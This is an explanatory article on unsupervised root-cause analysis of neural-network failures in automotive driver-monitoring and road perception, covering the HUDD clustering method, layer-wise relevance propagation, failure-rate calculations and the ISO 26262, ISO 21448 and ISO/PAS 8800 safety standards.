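# Unsupervised root-cause analysis of neural network failures in automotive perception

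## Perception networks, their failures and the meaning of root cause

Unsupervised root-cause analysis groups a neural network's mistakes so that engineers can see in which situations the network fails. In cars, these networks interpret camera images. Some cameras face the road and serve functions such as emergency braking and lane changing, while others face the cabin to detect a drowsy or inattentive driver. A deep neural network (DNN) computes its output from a very large number of learned weights, and engineers can learn almost nothing from reading those weights about why the network got a particular image wrong. The methods therefore group similar images on which the network failed, and an engineer examines each group to work out what its images have in common.

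Much of this work comes from the University of Luxembourg, whose researchers developed their methods on networks for IEE Sensing, a supplier of in-car sensing systems.

### Three tasks and their failures

IEE's gaze network has the simplest kind of output, a single class from a fixed list. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes how the network takes a cropped picture of an eye and assigns it to one of eight directions, such as top left or bottom centre. This is image classification, and a failure is a wrong class. The borders between classes are sharp. "Top centre" covers gaze angles from 67.5 to 112.5 degrees, so if the network puts an eye at 112 degrees in the neighbouring class, that counts as a failure just as much as putting it in the opposite one.

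Engineers can treat the driver's head pose in two ways. IEE's network classifies it into nine poses (straight, reclined, looking up and six kinds of turned). Other researchers have the network output numbers, which makes the task a regression. *GADS*, a lightweight head-pose model, predicts three angles: yaw (the head turns left or right), pitch (it nods) and roll (it tilts). *GADS* (2025) defines the error on one image as the mean of the three absolute errors,

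MAE = (|y − ŷ| + |p − p̂| + |r − r̂|) / 3,

where y, p and r are the true angles and the letters with hats are the predicted ones. *VGGT-HPE* (2026) reports its results in the same measure. A prediction that misses by 2, 3 and 10 degrees has an error of 5 degrees, and nothing in the formula settles whether 5 degrees is acceptable. Somebody has to draw a line. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, make this part of the definition: a regression network fails when its output differs from the true value by more than a threshold that a domain expert has set.

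The same group's face-landmark network performs position regression, locating 27 points on the eyes, brows, nose and mouth. It fails on an image when the average distance from the true points exceeds 4 pixels, a limit that IEE's engineers suggested. Because the limit applies to an average, a network could place 26 points within 2 pixels of their true positions, put the last one 54 pixels away, and still pass.

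Finding other cars on the road is an object detection task, in which the number of outputs varies from image to image. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) used CenterNet, a detection network, on dashboard camera images. They counted a failure when at least one predicted car position was more than 10 pixels from the true one. As worded, this rule covers misplaced cars but not cars that the network missed entirely. Ten pixels is also a larger error for a distant car than for a nearby one.

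All these limits are choices, and they affect the later analysis. Lowering the landmark limit from 4 pixels to 3 may make more images count as failures, which would change the set of failures to be grouped.

### Inside the network

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The first layer receives pixel values, and the last outputs the class or position. A training procedure runs repeatedly through the training set, a collection of images with known correct outputs, and adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the correct ones.

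Engineers then run the network on a test set, which contains images that were not used to train it, and compute its accuracy, the share of images it handles correctly. The gaze network of Fahmy and colleagues reached 95.95% on 132,630 test images. This left 5,371 failure-inducing images, far more than anyone would want to inspect one by one. Their head-pose network reached 94.45% on the training set but only 44.07% on the test set. They had built the training images from six computer models of faces and the test images from another, to imitate a driver who does not appear in the training data.

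Two by-products of a network are useful for grouping images. One is the feature vector, the list of numbers that represents an image at some layer of the network. Images with similar content tend to get similar lists, so the distance between two lists can measure how alike the images are. The list can also come from a network other than the one under study, such as VGG-16, which was trained on the general photograph collection ImageNet and gives 512 numbers for any image.

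The other is the heatmap, a table of scores for how much each pixel or neuron contributed to the output. In one of the published gaze examples, the high scores fall on the pupil and part of the eyelid. A heatmap can also cover the neurons of an inner layer, but it can then be large. For one layer of AlexNet, the design behind the gaze network, it has 169 × 256 entries, or about 43,000. Computing a heatmap requires access to the network's internals, which a carmaker that bought the network from a supplier may not have.

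### Grouping without a list of causes

Suppose that six images have failed, and that each has a feature vector of only two numbers, so it can be plotted as a point. Three of the points lie at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the other three at (8, 8), (8, 9) and (9, 8). Agglomerative clustering, a common procedure, starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. If the distance between two clusters is the distance between their nearest members, four joins, each across a distance of 1, leave two clusters of three points. A fifth join would be across a distance of about 9.2, and that jump is a good reason to stop. The arithmetic is the same with 512 numbers per image, but nobody can check the result by looking at a plot, and the place to stop is rarely so obvious.

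The procedure never used the meaning of the two coordinates. The first may follow the brightness of the cabin and the second the angle of the head, or neither may correspond to anything a person would name. An engineer has to look at the images to work out what, if anything, each coordinate represents.

Root-cause analysis is unsupervised when nobody has sorted the failures by cause beforehand. A supervised method learns from failures that have been sorted this way and can then recognise further failures of the same kinds. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) argue in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* that this is impractical for modern networks, because engineers cannot anticipate every potential cause and new ones appear when the configuration changes. Unsupervised analysis still requires someone to supply the correct output for every test image, so that the images the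 network got wrong can be identified.

The drawback is that there is usually no known correct grouping to check the results against. Attaoui and colleagues note that one then has to rely on internal measures such as the silhouette index, which scores how compact and well separated the clusters are. The six points above would score very well on it regardless of what their coordinates represented.

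### Two senses of root cause

In ordinary engineering, a root cause is something one can fix. Fahmy and colleagues begin their 2020 paper on HUDD, the first of the Luxembourg clustering methods, by defining a root cause this way, as a source of a defect whose removal reduces or eliminates the defect. They then explain that root-cause analysis for systems built on DNNs consists of characterising the inputs that lead to wrong results, which is a different task from finding a source to remove.

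Suppose the gaze images in a cluster of failures all show a head turned far to the left. That describes the input, and it would remain true however the network was changed. A shortage of such heads in the training set would be a defect, which an engineer could fix by adding images. Such a shortage is plausible because UnityEyes, the simulator that supplied the gaze images, produces very few heads at either end of its range. But the description alone does not establish that defect. As Fahmy and colleagues point out, one eye is barely visible when the head is turned that far. If the images lack the necessary information, adding more of the same sort may not help much, but a second camera might.

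The choice of remedy depends on the root cause. One of the gaze clusters contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction that none of the eight classes covers. More training images would not help there until someone added a ninth class.

Later papers mostly use the descriptive sense. Attaoui and colleagues (2023), for example, look for root causes in terms of the characteristics of the failing images. This is useful because safety standards call for identifying the situations in which a system may be unsafe, and an engineer can estimate how often drivers turn their heads without knowing what is wrong with the training set. The problem comes when such a description is treated as the defect itself. In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) rightly object to judging a test set by the number of failures it exposes, since one fault can make many images fail. They then estimate the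 number of faults by clustering the failing images and counting each cluster as one fault. They base this step on an earlier study in which researchers inspected heatmaps of the clusters and judged that images in the same cluster failed for the same underlying reason. The procedure does not include repairing a fault and checking whether its cluster disappears.

### Three claims about a cluster

A root-cause cluster can back up one of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

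1. The images are alike.
2. The condition they share raises the failure rate.
3. Removing the condition, or the defect behind it, removes the failure.

Images in a cluster are almost bound to be similar, but some of their similarities can be accidental. Fahmy and colleagues' 2022 method, SEDE, searches a simulator for images that resemble a cluster. They warn that such a search may get stuck on people with blue eyes whose heads are turned 45 degrees, although eye colour has no effect on the network's output. An engineer looking at those images would see both shared features but could not tell which one matters.

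Showing that a condition raises the failure rate also requires the images on which the network succeeded. Suppose a network fails on 100 of 1,000 test images, and 80 of those failures show a dark cabin. If 800 of the 1,000 images are dark, the network fails on 10% of both the dark and the bright images, so darkness does not raise the failure rate. If only 200 are dark, it fails on 40% of the dark images and 2.5% of the bright ones. The failing images are the same in both cases, so inspecting or clustering them cannot reveal the difference. SEDE therefore also generates images that are close to the failing ones but that the network handles correctly.

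Even a higher failure rate under one condition may mislead, because conditions often occur together. A turned head often comes with a shadow across the face, and the failures may depend on the head pose, the shadow, or only the combination. To find out, one can change a single factor and keep the rest fixed, either by brightening the same image and rerunning the network or by adding the missing kind of image to the training set and retraining. Brightening tests whether the shadow causes the failure, while retraining tests whether the suspected gap in the training data does, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

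Retraining a network to rely less on one factor can also make it more sensitive to others. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) describes experiments that vary factors such as background, lighting and camera angle in generated images and measure how strongly each one drives failure. In one experiment, a complex background was the dominant shortcut, a cue the network relied on when it should not have. The researchers retrained the network with a penalty on that dependence, and its measured sensitivity to background fell from 89.8 to 9.8. However, its sensitivity to camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5, and its sensitivity to light intensity rose from 10.3 to 97.6. The researchers call this sensitivity transfer and regard it as an open problem. A retrained network therefore has to be checked for new kinds of failure as well as the kind it was retrained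 to fix.

### Testing the network and testing the vehicle

So far, a failure has meant a wrong output on one image. Researchers call testing for such failures model-level or offline testing. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of self-driving cars in simulation and on a physical track, compares it to unit testing in ordinary software, where programmers check one component in isolation. In system-level or online testing, researchers run the network in a real or simulated vehicle and observe what the vehicle does. In a typical test, according to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a driving-assistance system steers a car along a generated road with a given length and number of bends, and it fails if the car leaves the lane.

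Offline and online testing can disagree, because in a moving car each output affects the next image. A slight steering error shifts the car, the camera then sees the road from a slightly worse position, and small errors can build up in ways that a fixed set of images doesn't capture. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared the two modes on steering networks. Offline testing missed many of the safety violations they found online, but large offline errors always led to severe violations online. For steering at least, a bad offline result should therefore be taken seriously, though a good one is only weak evidence that the network is safe.

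In the cabin, by contrast, a system can smooth over single mistakes. European rules require new cars to warn a distracted driver; the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation/Documents* (2023) gives the dates as July 2024 for new types and July 2026 for all vehicles. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), a car travelling at 50 km/h or more must normally give the warning once the driver has looked down for 3.5 seconds, and a brief image-processing artefact must not reset the timer. At 30 images per second, 3.5 seconds is about 105 images, so misclassifying an eye in one of them need not affect the warning.

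A hundred consecutive failures would cause a missed warning, and failures that share a condition tend to be consecutive. A driver who wears sunglasses, for example, wears them in every frame. The official test would not catch this by default, because the rules call for test drivers without glasses, masks or beards unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise. The clustering studies do not observe missed warnings either. Attaoui and colleagues say that their methods characterise networks tested on their own, and they leave the whole system to future work. But a cluster can reveal a condition that might persist for the full 3.5 seconds, which an accuracy of 96% cannot.

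## Why safety analysis sorts failures by cause

IEE's gaze detector failed on 5,371 of its 132,630 test images, about 4%. Someone assessing a car's safety needs to know the share of images on which the detector fails while people are driving. The two figures match only if each situation is as common in the test set as it is on the road.

### From test accuracy to the failure rate on the road

Divide all driving into scenarios that do not overlap, such as "head turned far to one side" and "any other head position". The failure rate in the field is then

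field failure rate = e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + … + eₙfₙ,

where e is the exposure, the share of camera images in real driving that belong to a scenario, and f is the network's failure rate within that scenario. The failure rate on a test set is the same sum, except that each scenario counts according to its share of the test images.

Fahmy and colleagues warn that a gaze network tested on simulated eyes can look very accurate on average and still be unsafe when the driver turns their head, because the simulator produces few such images. Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that far-turned heads make up 1% of the test images and that the network fails on 60% of them. Those 1,326 images would account for 796 of the 5,371 failures, and the network would fail on about 3.5% of the other 131,304 images. If drivers turned their heads that far 10% of the time and these failure rates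 held, the network would fail about 9% of the time, compared with 4% in the test.

| Scenario (invented shares) | Failure rate within it | Share of test images | Contribution to test failure rate | Share of driving | Contribution to field failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned far | 60% | 1% | 0.6% | 10% | 6.0% |
| All other images | 3.5% | 99% | 3.4% | 90% | 3.1% |
| Total | | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 9.1% |

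The same network now fails on about 9% of images instead of 4%. Far-turned heads cause 15% of the failures in the test and about two-thirds of those on the road. This difference also changes which repair is worth making first. Lowering the failure rate on far-turned heads to 3.5%, the rate for other images, would raise test accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points, but it would cut the field failure rate from 9.1% to 3.5%.

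This calculation needs a failure rate for each scenario, so the overall accuracy is not enough. Clustering the failures can suggest which scenarios to separate, but the exposures have to come from another source, such as recordings of drivers. The calculation also assumes that the network fails as often on a real turned head as on a simulated one, which may be false.

The sum treats all failures as equally bad, but some are more dangerous than others. Attaoui and colleagues discuss a network that checks whether a car seat is occupied and misreads child seats with a bag in them. They note that bags in child seats may be very common, but the result is a false alarm, whereas misreading the driver's gaze may keep the system from noticing that the driver is not watching the road. Engineers therefore have to judge each failure scenario by both its likelihood and its effect on safety.

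### Failures that come together

The gaze detector processes many images a second, so later images could make up for a failure on an earlier one if failures were independent. With a 4% chance of failure per image, ten consecutive images would then all fail with a probability of 0.04¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. At 30 images a second, with the images counted in separate groups of ten, that would happen about once in a million years of driving.

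But images taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same head in the same light. With the same invented numbers, if a head that is turned far stays turned for the whole group and the failures are otherwise independent, all ten images of a turned head would fail with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Since a tenth of all groups show a turned head, about 0.06% of groups would fail completely, or one every nine minutes. The failures may also be linked more closely. If the eye is hidden throughout 60% of the groups with a turned head and visible throughout the rest, either all ten images in such a group fail or none do. Then 6% of all groups fail completely, and ten images protect no better against this cause than one.

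Safety engineers call such failures dependent. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software vendor's glossary, defines them as failures whose probability of occurring together or in succession is not the product of their separate probabilities. ISO 26262 is the main international standard for faults in a car's electronics, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) sets out its vocabulary. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. In a common cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes two or more elements fail. If they also fail in the same manner, it is a common mode failure. The standard's example is a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state when they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays small and the system does not detect the fault.

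One gaze-detection design that IEE considered could suffer both cascading and common-cause failures. According to Fahmy and colleagues, it has three networks. The first finds the face landmarks and crops the image around each eye, and the other two classify the gaze of the left and right eyes. If the first network crops the wrong part of the face, both eye networks receive useless images, which is a cascading failure. A dark cabin that makes both eye networks fail is a common cause. If they then report the same wrong direction, comparing their outputs will not reveal the mistake.

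ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) requires an analysis of dependent failures and includes an annex with a framework for identifying them. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* describes the purpose as determining whether a single event can violate a safety goal by defeating elements that should be independent. The same reasoning applies to neural network failures, although strictly speaking ten outputs of one network are not ten elements, and an eye hidden from a working camera is not an electronic fault. Before engineers count a second network or a later image as protection, they have to ask whether the cause of the first failure will affect it too.

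Root-cause clusters can help here by supplying a list of causes to ask about, but they do not measure how much the two eye networks' failures depend on each other. If each network fails on 4% of images, both would fail at once on 0.16% of images if their failures were independent, and on 4% if they were completely dependent. To measure the actual rate, engineers have to run both networks on matching images of the same drivers and count the joint failures.

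### What the three standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. In the hazard analysis, engineers identify what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle and set safety goals. Requirements then carry one of four integrity levels, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). The standard does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. That leaves a large gap for a neural network, which can misread an image while every chip and line of code works as designed.

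*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers this gap. It applies to functions that depend on sensors and complex algorithms to understand a situation, including emergency braking and driving automation at levels 1 to 5. Engineers applying it look for functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of technical capability, and for the triggering conditions that activate them.

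ISO (2022) distinguishes triggering conditions from functional insufficiencies using the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, and the functional insufficiency is the system's poor perception. These terms separate two senses of "root cause" that the clustering literature tends to conflate. For example, "head turned far left" is a candidate triggering condition, while a shortage of such heads in the training set is a possible source of the insufficiency. In the standard's terms, the network's wrong output on an image is an output insufficiency, which becomes dangerous only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle or leaves the system unable to deal with foreseeable misuse.

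Under the standard, a triggering condition is only *potential* until someone establishes that it can cause the unwanted reaction. Most root-cause clusters belong in this category until further tests show which of their shared features can cause it.

One of ISO's examples involves a driver-monitoring camera in a car that steers itself on the highway under the driver's supervision. Harm occurs only if, in the same scenario, the driver is inattentive, some condition makes the camera system miss this, and another condition makes the car follow a wrong path. Multiplying the small probabilities of these three events would give far too low an estimate of the probability of harm, because the first two can have a common cause. For example, a driver who turns far to one side to talk to a passenger stops watching the road and also hides an eye from the camera.

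ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. Engineers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk, but they must also estimate the risk from hazardous scenarios nobody has identified yet. They compare the results with an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour or accidents per kilometre. They cannot compare an accuracy of 95.95% per image with such a limit until they work out how often the scenarios occur and what the vehicle does when the network fails.

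A third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI components. It covers the risk that their output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors will cause undesired vehicle behaviour, and it describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that the risk is acceptable. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks.

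None of the three documents requires clustering in its published scope. Fahmy and colleagues offer it as one way to identify unsafe situations. An engineer could also use expert checklists, accident data or systematic tests in a simulator. An older edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2011), allowed methods outside its tables if engineers explained why the method met the requirement. A company that relies on clustering should be able to justify it similarly, by showing that its clusters correspond to conditions that matter.

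ISO lists the current editions of all three of these documents as due for revision. The comment period for a new working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* closed on 3 March 2026, and its scope still includes the analysis of dependent failures. A third edition of Part 6, which covers software, is at the stage where member bodies review the draft. ISO has scheduled a twelve-week ballot on Part 8, which covers supporting processes, for 14 October 2026.

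The guidance on AI may change further. ISO marked the 2024 specification for revision in February 2026 and now plans a series of standards numbered 8800. It registered the first part, on vocabulary, on 7 October 2026. ISO intends the second part to set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts to set more detailed requirements for methods such as machine learning. Work on a separate ISO technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June 2026. If ISO ever recommends particular techniques for analysing a network's failures, it seems most likely to do so in these documents.

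### Matching the countermeasure to the cause

More training data is the natural remedy when the network has seen too few examples of something visible in the image. Fahmy and colleagues attribute failures on eyes near the border between two gaze classes to this cause, and they add images of such eyes and retrain the network. For some of these failures, reconsidering the requirement may be enough. If a warning function only needs to know whether the driver is looking at the road, confusing two neighbouring upward directions may do no harm.

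When a network's permitted outputs don't include the right answer, as they didn't for closed eyes or eyes looking straight ahead, engineers have to add a class before they retrain it. Under ISO 21448, the missing class would count as an insufficiency of specification. The standard's example is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it.

An added sensor must not be vulnerable to the cause that made the existing one fail, so the analysis has to consider dependent failures again. A second ordinary camera may help when a turned head hides an eye from the first, but do nothing about a dark cabin. For the bag in the child seat, Attaoui and colleagues suggest first retraining with more examples of objects in child seats and, if that does not work, adding a component such as radar. Retraining first also tests the diagnosis.

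Another option is to limit when the function can be used. ISO 21448 includes functional restrictions and the handover of authority among its measures. For example, a manufacturer could prevent a hands-free driving function from starting while the camera cannot see the driver's eyes. This works only if the car can detect the condition in operation, so a written description, such as a head angle above some value, is much more useful than a folder of similar images.

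Some failures require no change to the car. Fahmy and colleagues used HUDD to group gaze failures, and one group contained simulated face positions that are unlikely in a real driver. The fault was in the control of the simulator. Retraining the network on such images would put effort into a scenario with almost no exposure.

### Scenarios missing from the test set

Clustering only works on failures that somebody has observed. If no test image shows a driver in sunglasses, no algorithm can group failures caused by sunglasses. In the terms of ISO 21448, clustering can help engineers understand hazardous scenarios already in their data, but it cannot estimate the risk from those that are absent. Fahmy and colleagues accept this limit. In their reading of the standard's 2019 predecessor, engineers may set an accuracy target, but meeting it is not enough, and they remain liable for hazardous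 scenarios missing from the test set.

Enlarging the test set helps only to a degree, because even a large sample can miss rare conditions. If a condition appears in one of every million images on the road, a random sample of 132,630 images has about an 88% chance of containing no examples of it. With simulated images, the number may not matter at all, since a simulator that cannot draw sunglasses will omit them however many images it generates.

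Fahmy and colleagues claim only that clustering makes safety analysis robust "to some extent" to imperfect test sets, because it brings out unsafe conditions that are present but rare. Suppose that ten of the 5,371 failures involve sunglasses. Correcting them would raise accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice, and an engineer who inspected 100 failures at random would have only about a one in six chance of seeing any of them. If the ten images form their own cluster, the engineer will see them when going through the clusters. Such small groups may not stay separate, however. Attaoui and colleagues examined this in their test of 99 clustering pipelines by including causes that affected less than 10% of the failing images.

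So the claim is plausible for rare scenarios but does not extend to those absent from the data. Engineers need new data to find those scenarios. ISO 21448 gives long-term vehicle testing and the monitoring of field incidents as examples of suitable measures. Clustering can sort the failures these measures find, but someone must first label the images from customers' cars.

HUDD reduces this labelling work by selecting the new images closest to the existing clusters. This is sensible for retraining on known causes, but it relies on the assumption that the new images contain the same causes of failure as the test set, in the same proportions. Images that would reveal a new kind of failure may lie far from every cluster, and HUDD could then leave them out.

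## HUDD, which groups failures by neuron relevance

If two images fail for the same reason, the same neurons should have contributed to both wrong outputs. Fahmy and colleagues built Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (HUDD) on this idea. The method computes heatmaps of the network's inner layers for every failing image, measures how much the heatmaps differ, and groups images with similar heatmaps. It uses inner layers rather than pixels because inner layers tend to filter out details such as the background.

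### Passing relevance back through the network

HUDD computes its heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the score of the class that the network chose, which for a failing image is the wrong class. It divides this score among the neurons of the previous layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons before it, and so on back to the pixels. Neuron i receives

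Rᵢ = Σₗ (zᵢₗ / Σₘ zₘₗ) × Rₗ,

where Rₗ is the relevance of neuron l in the next layer, zᵢₗ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron l, and the sum over m adds up the contributions of all the neurons that feed into l. In a linear layer, zᵢₗ is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to l, with negative weights counted as zero.

Suppose an output neuron has a relevance of 10 and two neurons feed into it. The first has an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 0.6. The second has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.2, so it contributes 0.4. LRP splits the relevance in proportion to these contributions, so the first neuron receives 6 and the second receives 4. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes as an important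 property of LRP.

A third neuron with an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.1 would lower the output, but its contribution would count as zero and the shares would remain 6 and 4. This rule could hide some causes of failure. A network may choose the wrong class because a neuron that normally counts against that class stayed inactive. The neuron gets no relevance through that connection whether it is active or not, so the heatmap doesn't show the difference.

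The face-landmark network has 27 outputs instead of one chosen class. For each image, Fahmy and colleagues start from the landmark that the network placed farthest from its true position. They then group the failures by which of seven face elements, such as the nose or the left eye, contains that landmark, and cluster each group separately.

HUDD's developers chose LRP because it scores every neuron in every layer, while methods that have access only to the network's output can score only the pixels. They also rejected Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, on the grounds that it does not work with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. This is puzzling because *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) describes Grad-CAM as designed for convolutional networks.

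### From heatmaps to clusters

Relevance scores cover different ranges in different layers, so HUDD first rescales each layer's heatmaps to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores at that layer across all the failing images. The distance between two heatmaps is then the square root of the sum of their squared differences. If two tiny heatmaps contain the scores (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), the differences are 0.3 and 0.4 and the distance is 0.5. The 5,371 gaze failures form about 14.4 million pairs, and HUDD needs the distance for each pair at each layer. Computing the heatmaps, distances and clusters took between 40 minutes and 14 hours, depending on the network.

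HUDD groups the images by agglomerative clustering. The six-point example in the first section joined the clusters with the nearest members, but HUDD uses Ward linkage, which joins the two clusters whose merger adds least to the squared distances between the images and the centres of their clusters. For clusters of nₐ and n_b images whose centres are a distance d apart, the merger adds

nₐ × n_b / (nₐ + n_b) × d².

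The increase in squared error from a merge depends on cluster size as well as distance, so Ward linkage can merge a small cluster with a rare cause into a large one even when other clusters are closer together. Suppose 500 failures with a common cause form two halves of 250, with centres 2 apart, and ten images of drivers in sunglasses have a centre 4 away from the nearer half's. Merging the two halves would add 250 × 250 / 500 × 2² = 500, but merging the sunglasses images with the nearer half would add only 10 × 250 / 260 × 4², or about 154. Ward linkage therefore merges the sunglasses images first, while the common cause is still split in two. The ten images would have to be more than about 7.2 away to stay separate until the halves merged.

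With Ward linkage, a rare cause therefore gets its own cluster only if its heatmaps are very different from the rest. Otherwise the engineer may see two clusters for one common cause and none for the sunglasses.

### Choosing where to stop and which layer to use

To decide how many clusters to keep, HUDD computes the average distance between pairs of images within each cluster and combines these averages into a weighted intra-cluster distance (WICD):

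WICD = (D₁n₁/n + D₂n₂/n + … + Dₖnₖ/n) / k.

Here Dⱼ is the average distance within cluster j, nⱼ is the number of images in it, n is the number of failing images and k is the number of clusters. The score falls as k rises, quickly at first and then slowly.

HUDD takes the slope of this curve and looks for its knee, the point where the slope stops changing much. The knee-point method scales both axes to run from 0 to 1, draws a straight line between the curve's ends and picks the point farthest from the line. For instance, if the scaled heights for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 clusters are 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the line passes through 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The largest gap, 0.35, is at four clusters. HUDD repeats the procedure for each layer and keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest WICD.

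This comparison between layers isn't fair. The fractions nⱼ/n already add up to 1, so the sum in brackets is a complete weighted average, and dividing it by k favors a layer simply for having more clusters. Distances also grow with the number of entries in a heatmap. The heatmap of AlexNet's eighth layer has 169 × 256 = 43,264 entries, and that of the tenth has 4,096. If two heatmaps typically differ by 0.1 per entry, their distance is 0.1 × √43,264 = 20.8 in the eighth layer and 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 in the tenth.

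| Layer | Entries | Difference per entry (invented) | Average distance within a cluster | Clusters (invented) | WICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 4,096 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 16 | 0.4 |
| Eighth | 43,264 | 0.1 | 20.8 | 16 | 1.3 |
| Eighth, with more clusters | 43,264 | 0.1 | 20.8 | 52 | 0.4 |

The clusters in all three rows are equally tight per entry. With 16 clusters each, the tenth layer scores better than the eighth because it is smaller. The eighth layer matches it only when HUDD divides it into 52 clusters.

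The rescaling can distort the comparison further. One extreme score in one image can stretch a layer's range tenfold, which shrinks almost all the other differences to a tenth of their size. The clusters in that layer hardly change, but its WICD falls sharply, so HUDD may select the layer.

The extra division by k may also affect the number of clusters within a layer. Fahmy and colleagues say that the plain average distance falls too smoothly to show a clear bend, while WICD has a distinct one. Part of that bend could come from the division, because 1/k drops steeply and then levels off whatever the data. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) gives the same formula, so it is probably not a misprint, although the software could compute something else.

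A fairer score would drop the division by k and use a scale-independent measure, such as the silhouette index. Engineers can also check the choice of layer by hand, because the tool saves the clusters for every layer (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022, *HUDD*). Clusters from another layer might have been more useful, though the unfair comparison does not make the selected ones wrong.

### How many images an engineer has to inspect

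Fahmy and colleagues applied HUDD to four of IEE's networks, all tested on simulated images, and to two networks tested on photographs. They assumed an engineer would look at five images per cluster.

| Network | Failures | Clusters | Images to inspect | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 80 | 1.49% |
| Eye closure | 506 | 14 | 70 | 13.82% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 85 | 5.38% |
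| Face landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 355 | 22.84% |
| Eyeglasses (photographs) | 838 | 14 | 70 | 8.35% |
| Traffic signs (photographs) | 2,317 | 20 | 100 | 4.31% |

For five of the six networks, the engineer would inspect 100 images or fewer. The percentage of failures inspected depends mostly on how many failures the network had. The gaze and eyeglasses networks require 80 and 70 images, which are 1.49% and 8.35% of their failures.

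The landmark network has so many clusters because Fahmy and colleagues ran the clustering separately for each face element, which gave about ten clusters per element. The 71 clusters may have fewer than 71 causes, because a single shadow across the face could displace landmarks on the brows, eyes and mouth in different images and produce a separate cluster for each. IEE's engineers accepted the larger number because the task is complex.

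An engineer who looks at only five images from a cluster can also miss a second cause. The gaze clusters contain about 336 images on average. If 90% of the images in a cluster have one cause and 10% have another, five random images will all show the first cause about 59% of the time. The tool helps by turning each cluster into an animation, which Fahmy and colleagues set to about 100 images a minute. At that speed, an engineer could watch all the gaze failures in under an hour, but probably couldn't study any of them closely.

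The gaze clusters suggest that the heatmaps contain more information than the network's wrong output alone. One cluster contains eyes looking straight ahead, which the network had assigned to different classes, including "top centre" and "top left". Another contains eyes looking near the border between "top centre" and "top right", which the network had also classified as "top centre". Sorting the failures by the network's output would have split the first cluster and grouped some of its images with those in the second.

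### Checking the clusters against the simulator

Simulated images come with the settings that produced them, such as the angle of the head or the brightness of the light. Fahmy and colleagues used these settings to check whether the images in a cluster are alike. For each cluster and setting they computed

variance reduction = 1 − (variance within the cluster / variance across all failures).

If the head angles of the failing images are spread evenly between 160 and 220 degrees, their variance is 300, so a cluster with a variance of 30 has a reduction of 90%. Fahmy and colleagues considered that an engineer would notice what a cluster's images had in common if the variance of at least one setting fell by at least 50%. All the gaze and head-pose clusters met this threshold, as did 96% of the landmark clusters and 57% of the eye-closure clusters.

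Landmark clusters could meet the 50% threshold fairly easily by chance. They contain about 22 images on average, and the researchers checked 54 coordinates for each cluster. If each coordinate follows a bell curve, a random group of 22 images has about a 3% chance of halving the variance of a given coordinate. If the 54 coordinates were also independent, roughly four in five random groups would halve the variance of at least one. The real rate must be lower, since landmarks on the same face move together. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), by Attaoui and colleagues, reports that 85% of HUDD's landmark clusters also reach a 90% reduction, which random groups of that size would hardly ever do. The landmark clusters therefore do contain similar images, but the 90% threshold is much better evidence of this than the 50% one.

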